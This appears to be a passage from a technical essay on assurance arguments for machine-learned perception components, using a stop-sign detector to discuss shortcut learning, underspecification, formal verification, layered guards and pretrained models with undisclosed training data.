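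The gap affects even the stop-sign detector. A lorry may be carrying a new stop sign to a building site, or a sign beside a fork may apply only to the left-hand road. Both images contain a stop sign, but a car that is following the lorry or turning right should not stop. SR1 therefore requires detection only of signs "on the planned path". The image alone then does not determine the correct output, because two cars at the fork could record the same image but need different outputs. The team has to notice this problem before it can add the route as an input or leave the decision to another component.

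For narrow tasks, premise 1 can be close enough to true. Burton and Herd cite an earlier safety argument for a simple learned function, which was convincing because the developers could establish the relevant properties of the model and its environment with high certainty. Another option is to simplify the intended behaviour. Since nobody can fully define a pedestrian, Burton and Herd suggest requiring a car to detect every obstacle, human or not. This covers people in strange costumes, but braking for harmless objects such as plastic bags creates new hazards.

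Simplifying helps less in an environment that nobody can describe fully enough to define the desired behaviour for every set of conditions. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) call such an environment an open context.

### Two functions that agree on all the data

Suppose every stop sign in the development, internal test and verification data stands on a pole. Function A reports a stop sign wherever it finds a red octagon with the right lettering. Function B also requires a pole underneath. The two functions give identical outputs on every image in all three datasets. But if a lorry knocks down a pole and a worker holds up the sign at the junction, only function A reports it.

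If two functions, A and B, have the same training loss and verification score, the team cannot tell from its data which one it has trained. The dataset meets its requirements equally well in either case. An argument that cites only the data and the scores therefore supports the claim that the component computes A just as strongly as the claim that it computes B.

The data do limit how often the two functions can differ. If the verification set is a representative sample of 5,000 independent signs and all of them have poles, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most 0.06% of signs on the road lack one. That bound may be enough for a claim about the average miss rate, but the team can't use it to predict which signs the detector will miss or how much harm the misses will cause. A junction with a worker standing in it is probably more dangerous than most.

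### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives an example using pictures of stars and moons. In the training data, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A network could separate them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by location. A simple network learned location, and its performance fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have used that rule. Networks with different designs can therefore learn different behaviour from the same dataset.

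Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on different data. *Ensuring medical AI safety* describes one in skin photographs, where sticking plasters appear mostly beside harmless lesions. Models learn to associate plasters with harmless lesions, which could be fatal for a patient who has a plaster beside a melanoma.

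Testing a model at another hospital can reveal that it relies on a shortcut, but a model that passes may still rely on one. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on 408 COVID-19 X-rays gathered from publications and websites and 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers swapped the markers that show left and right between positive and negative images. Inserting a marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 and had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches.

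The networks also relied on how patients were positioned, and this clue carried over to the Spanish data. Some of their performance on the external test may therefore also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance reflected genuine signs of disease, although they did not measure the exact share.

### Underspecification

Some shortcuts improve the score. If doctors draw ink marks around lesions they suspect, the marks contain information that the lesion may not, so the highest-scoring model will use them. Retraining on the same data would probably produce the same fault, but the team can fix it by collecting images without ink.

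D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, study a different problem, underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed used in training, then determine which of these models the team gets.

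Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. With $\beta = 0.3$ per day and $D = 10$ days, the rate is 0.2 per day. With $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, it is also 0.2. Both settings fit the early case counts equally well, but in the standard model the first leads to a peak with 30% of the population infected at once and the second to a peak of 4.5%. The equations are correct in both cases, and more early case counts would not help. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would.

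D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images. The table shows each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets. The distortions are at their strongest setting.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
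|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The spread in scores among the ResNet-50 copies was 24 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and scores on ordinary images did little to predict which copies would do better on pixelated ones. The spread under changed brightness was small, so the training data determined some kinds of behaviour much more tightly than others.

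The spread of 2.4 points among the copies is better evidence against premise 4 than the average fall of 56 points on pixelated images, because every copy had the same training data. The fall is still more alarming for a safety case. Even on the ordinary images, where their scores were equal, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed 16% of the time on average.

The same team trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The versions' scores varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), although there were only 287 images from the unfamiliar camera type.

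Later studies have found effects of very different sizes. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested a pretrained language model on a popular collection of real and fake news. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate, was 0.9995 on validation data and 0.26 on articles about new topics. Part of the drop came from a change in the proportion of fake articles, but correcting for this raised the score only to 0.69, compared with 0.94 for a simple linear model. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average fall in AUC of only about 0.019 for the worst-affected group of models.

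A team can look for underspecification by training several copies of its detector and comparing their outputs on unlabelled road images. If the copies disagree on an image, the training data do not determine the detector's behaviour there. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data encode the intended behaviour, because all the copies may have learned to rely on the same unintended cue, such as a pole.

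### Checking data against the team's own list

Premise 2 requires the sampling to be adequate, and teams judge adequacy against a list of conditions. The people who write the list often also plan the recordings and program the simulator. If none of them thinks of hand-held signs, the signs will be missing from both the list and the dataset, and the dataset will pass the check despite the gap.

The safety argument that Burton and Herd examine has the same weak point. One of its claims is that developers have defined the input domain well enough to ensure that the safety requirements, training data and test data are complete. The proposed evidence includes standard vocabularies for describing the domain, conditions already known to cause failures, and observations from the field. Burton and Herd consider the vocabularies inherently qualitative evidence, which leaves room for severe uncertainty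 or ignorance.

The problem also affects the monitors that should catch omissions. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs, for example, needs a definition of familiar ones.

A team can weaken the circularity by using sources that do not share the team's assumptions, such as accident reports, field recordings and hazard lists from other industries. DeGrave and colleagues also used a method that needs no list. They trained networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and found that the networks altered markers, annotations and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. A person still had to recognise those changes as irrelevant to the disease, and the method can reveal only differences present in the data.

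### Requirements from outside the dataset

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, use human perception as the standard. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the model's either. They measure the size of a visible, harmful change as

$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF},$$

where VIF is an established image-quality score that equals 1 for an undamaged image. About 2,000 people looked for cars in images with eight kinds of distortion. For frost, the results gave two requirements: the model's accuracy must not fall while $\Delta_v$ is at most 0.84, and its answers must stay as consistent as before while $\Delta_v$ is at most 0.91.

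This method measures how much frost is reasonable instead of relying on an engineer's guess. The choice of distortions also depends less on the team, because Hu and colleagues used a published checklist of computer vision hazards to select them. They considered 1,470 entries, of which 954 were relevant. They then tested 13 models and found weaknesses that existing methods had missed.

However, the accuracy requirement compares a model only with itself, so a detector that misses 20% of signs in both clear and frosty images would pass. The eight distortions alter the whole image, so they would not produce a sign held by a worker instead of mounted on a pole. The principle still covers the hand-held sign, because people would recognise it, but somebody has to think of testing it.

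Causal models of the environment can help teams choose such tests. A team could draw a diagram in which the sign creates the duty to stop and the pole only holds the sign up. The diagram implies that removing the pole should not change the output, so the team knows to collect images of signs without poles. DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap was a test of this kind. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) similarly uses clinicians' knowledge to constrain a prostate cancer model where the data do not determine its behaviour. Like an ontology, though, the diagram does not cover cases that depend on something the team left out.

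Formal verification can establish a property for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tested. Rueß and Burton use the example of emergency braking. If $S$ is the set of safe states and $EB(S)$ the set of states that braking can lead to from them, engineers try to prove that

$$EB(S) \subseteq S.$$

The proof would cover every state in $S$, but it assumes that the car identifies its current state correctly. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the car may brake in a way that would be correct only if the road were empty.

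Formal verification is harder to apply to the camera's network because nobody has a formula for a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Engineers can prove that small enough changes to a particular image won't alter the network's answer, but Burton and Herd note that such methods scale poorly. These proofs also wouldn't cover a photograph of the worker, because it would differ too much from every tested image.

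### Locating the uncertainty

Burton and Herd propose examining the confidence behind each step of a safety argument by asking whether the step's stated context is valid, whether its evidence is sound, and whether that evidence supports the conclusion. They also distinguish uncertainty that statistics can measure from uncertainty about whether the evidence is complete and whether anyone understands the structure of the problem.

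For the stop-sign detector, an upper limit on the miss rate covers only the uncertainty that statistics can measure. It does not show whether the images represent the road or whether the list of conditions omits something important. A high-confidence argument requires uncertainty to be mild at every level, so a larger test cannot make up for ignorance about the operating domain.

The analysis helps developers decide where to direct effort, but it does not remove the uncertainty, and numerical confidence scores for an argument still depend on subjective judgement. If the greatest doubt concerns the list of conditions, Burton and Herd would restrict where the system operates, simplify its task, or collect more observations in service. Adding 50,000 more images of the same kind would do little to reduce that doubt.

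### Trusting the learned component less

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept that developers cannot currently understand learned components well enough to rule out faults. They therefore aim to minimise trust in these components through defence in depth, where simpler systems guard each one and limit the harm from its failures. They contrast this with trying to make the component itself trustworthy through careful training and testing, and recognise that real systems will need some of both. Their approach resembles older methods for using bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

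For the stop-sign detector, the guard could be a map of known stop signs. If the worker holds up the sign at a junction on the map, the car slows down even when the detector computes function B. This works even if nobody thought of hand-held signs. The map would not help with a temporary sign at new roadworks, so the car would need another layer of protection there.

A guard helps less if it fails in the same situations as the detector. If the detector and the guard each miss one sign in 1,000, independently of each other, both fail on one sign in a million. If 1% of the detector's misses occur in scenes where the guard always fails too, both fail on about 11 signs in a million. A second network trained on the same images could easily share the first one's dependence on poles.

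Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards for systems such as cars often need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. They suggest guarding those guards with simpler or different systems until engineers can assure the last layer conventionally. This seems the best of the replies, because it does not require the dataset to encode all of the intended behaviour. The data argument only has to support a modest failure rate for one component, though the team must also show that the layers do not fail together.

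### Pretrained models and undisclosed data

A team may build its component by fine-tuning a general model that another company trained. If that company keeps its training data secret, the team cannot inspect most of the examples that shaped the component.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models built for a specific purpose from general-purpose models. For a model built for a specific purpose, the argument concentrates on justifying the training and test data. For a general-purpose model, the evidence comes mainly from evaluations, independent audits and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The paper defines a general-purpose model as one whose developers did not explicitly consider the final system. There was therefore no particular operating domain for its training data to be relevant to, so publishing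 the data would not by itself provide a relevance argument.

Language models also cast doubt on premises 1 and 3. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers train these models on massive, uncurated data with a simple objective, such as predicting the next token, and discover their capabilities afterwards. The "correct output" in such training is whatever someone wrote next, which may be false, rude or dangerous as an answer to a user.

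Fine-tuning on good data does not reliably remove what a model learned earlier. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models performed about equally well, but they differed in how strongly their associations of gender with occupation correlated with the actual share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and differed systematically between the five pretrained versions.

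Models for analysing tissue slides inherit a similar problem. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pretrained models and found that all strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. When classifiers built on these models confused types of cancer, the errors could be traced to similar-looking images from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later study of 20 such models that found none fully robust, even after researchers corrected for staining and batch differences.

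*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) treats such inherited associations as an unobserved confounder, a hidden factor that influences the model's answers. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns and found that 15 models that process images and text often relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before, but lowered their overall performance.

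The team can still argue that its own fine-tuning data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, but those data explain only part of the component's behaviour. The argument then relies mainly on verification data, as it does under EASA's guidance for models bought ready-made. The supplier may have trained the model on public test images, so the team should use images it recorded after that training finished. The team also needs a fixed version of the model. Lee and colleagues warn that suppliers may update their models outside the system owner's control.

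Testing can reveal a good deal about a model even when nobody can inspect its data. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compared 20 models on three benchmarks and found that their robustness rankings were largely consistent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), however, found that rankings of models for satellite images were unstable when conditions differed from those in the clean test data. Under those conditions, models pretrained on satellite images were no more accurate than general-purpose ones, so pretraining on data from the right domain did not guarantee an advantage.

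A pretrained model may also be the safer choice. BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every distortion in the table, although its larger size may explain part of the difference. A team could therefore have to choose between a detector with well-documented training data and one with undisclosed data but fewer misses. If the detector with undisclosed data also misses less on independent images from the operating domain, it is the better component, because documentation of the other detector's training data would not have shown which function that detector had learned. The team would need stronger guards around the detector it chose, because it would have less information about where that detector will fail.
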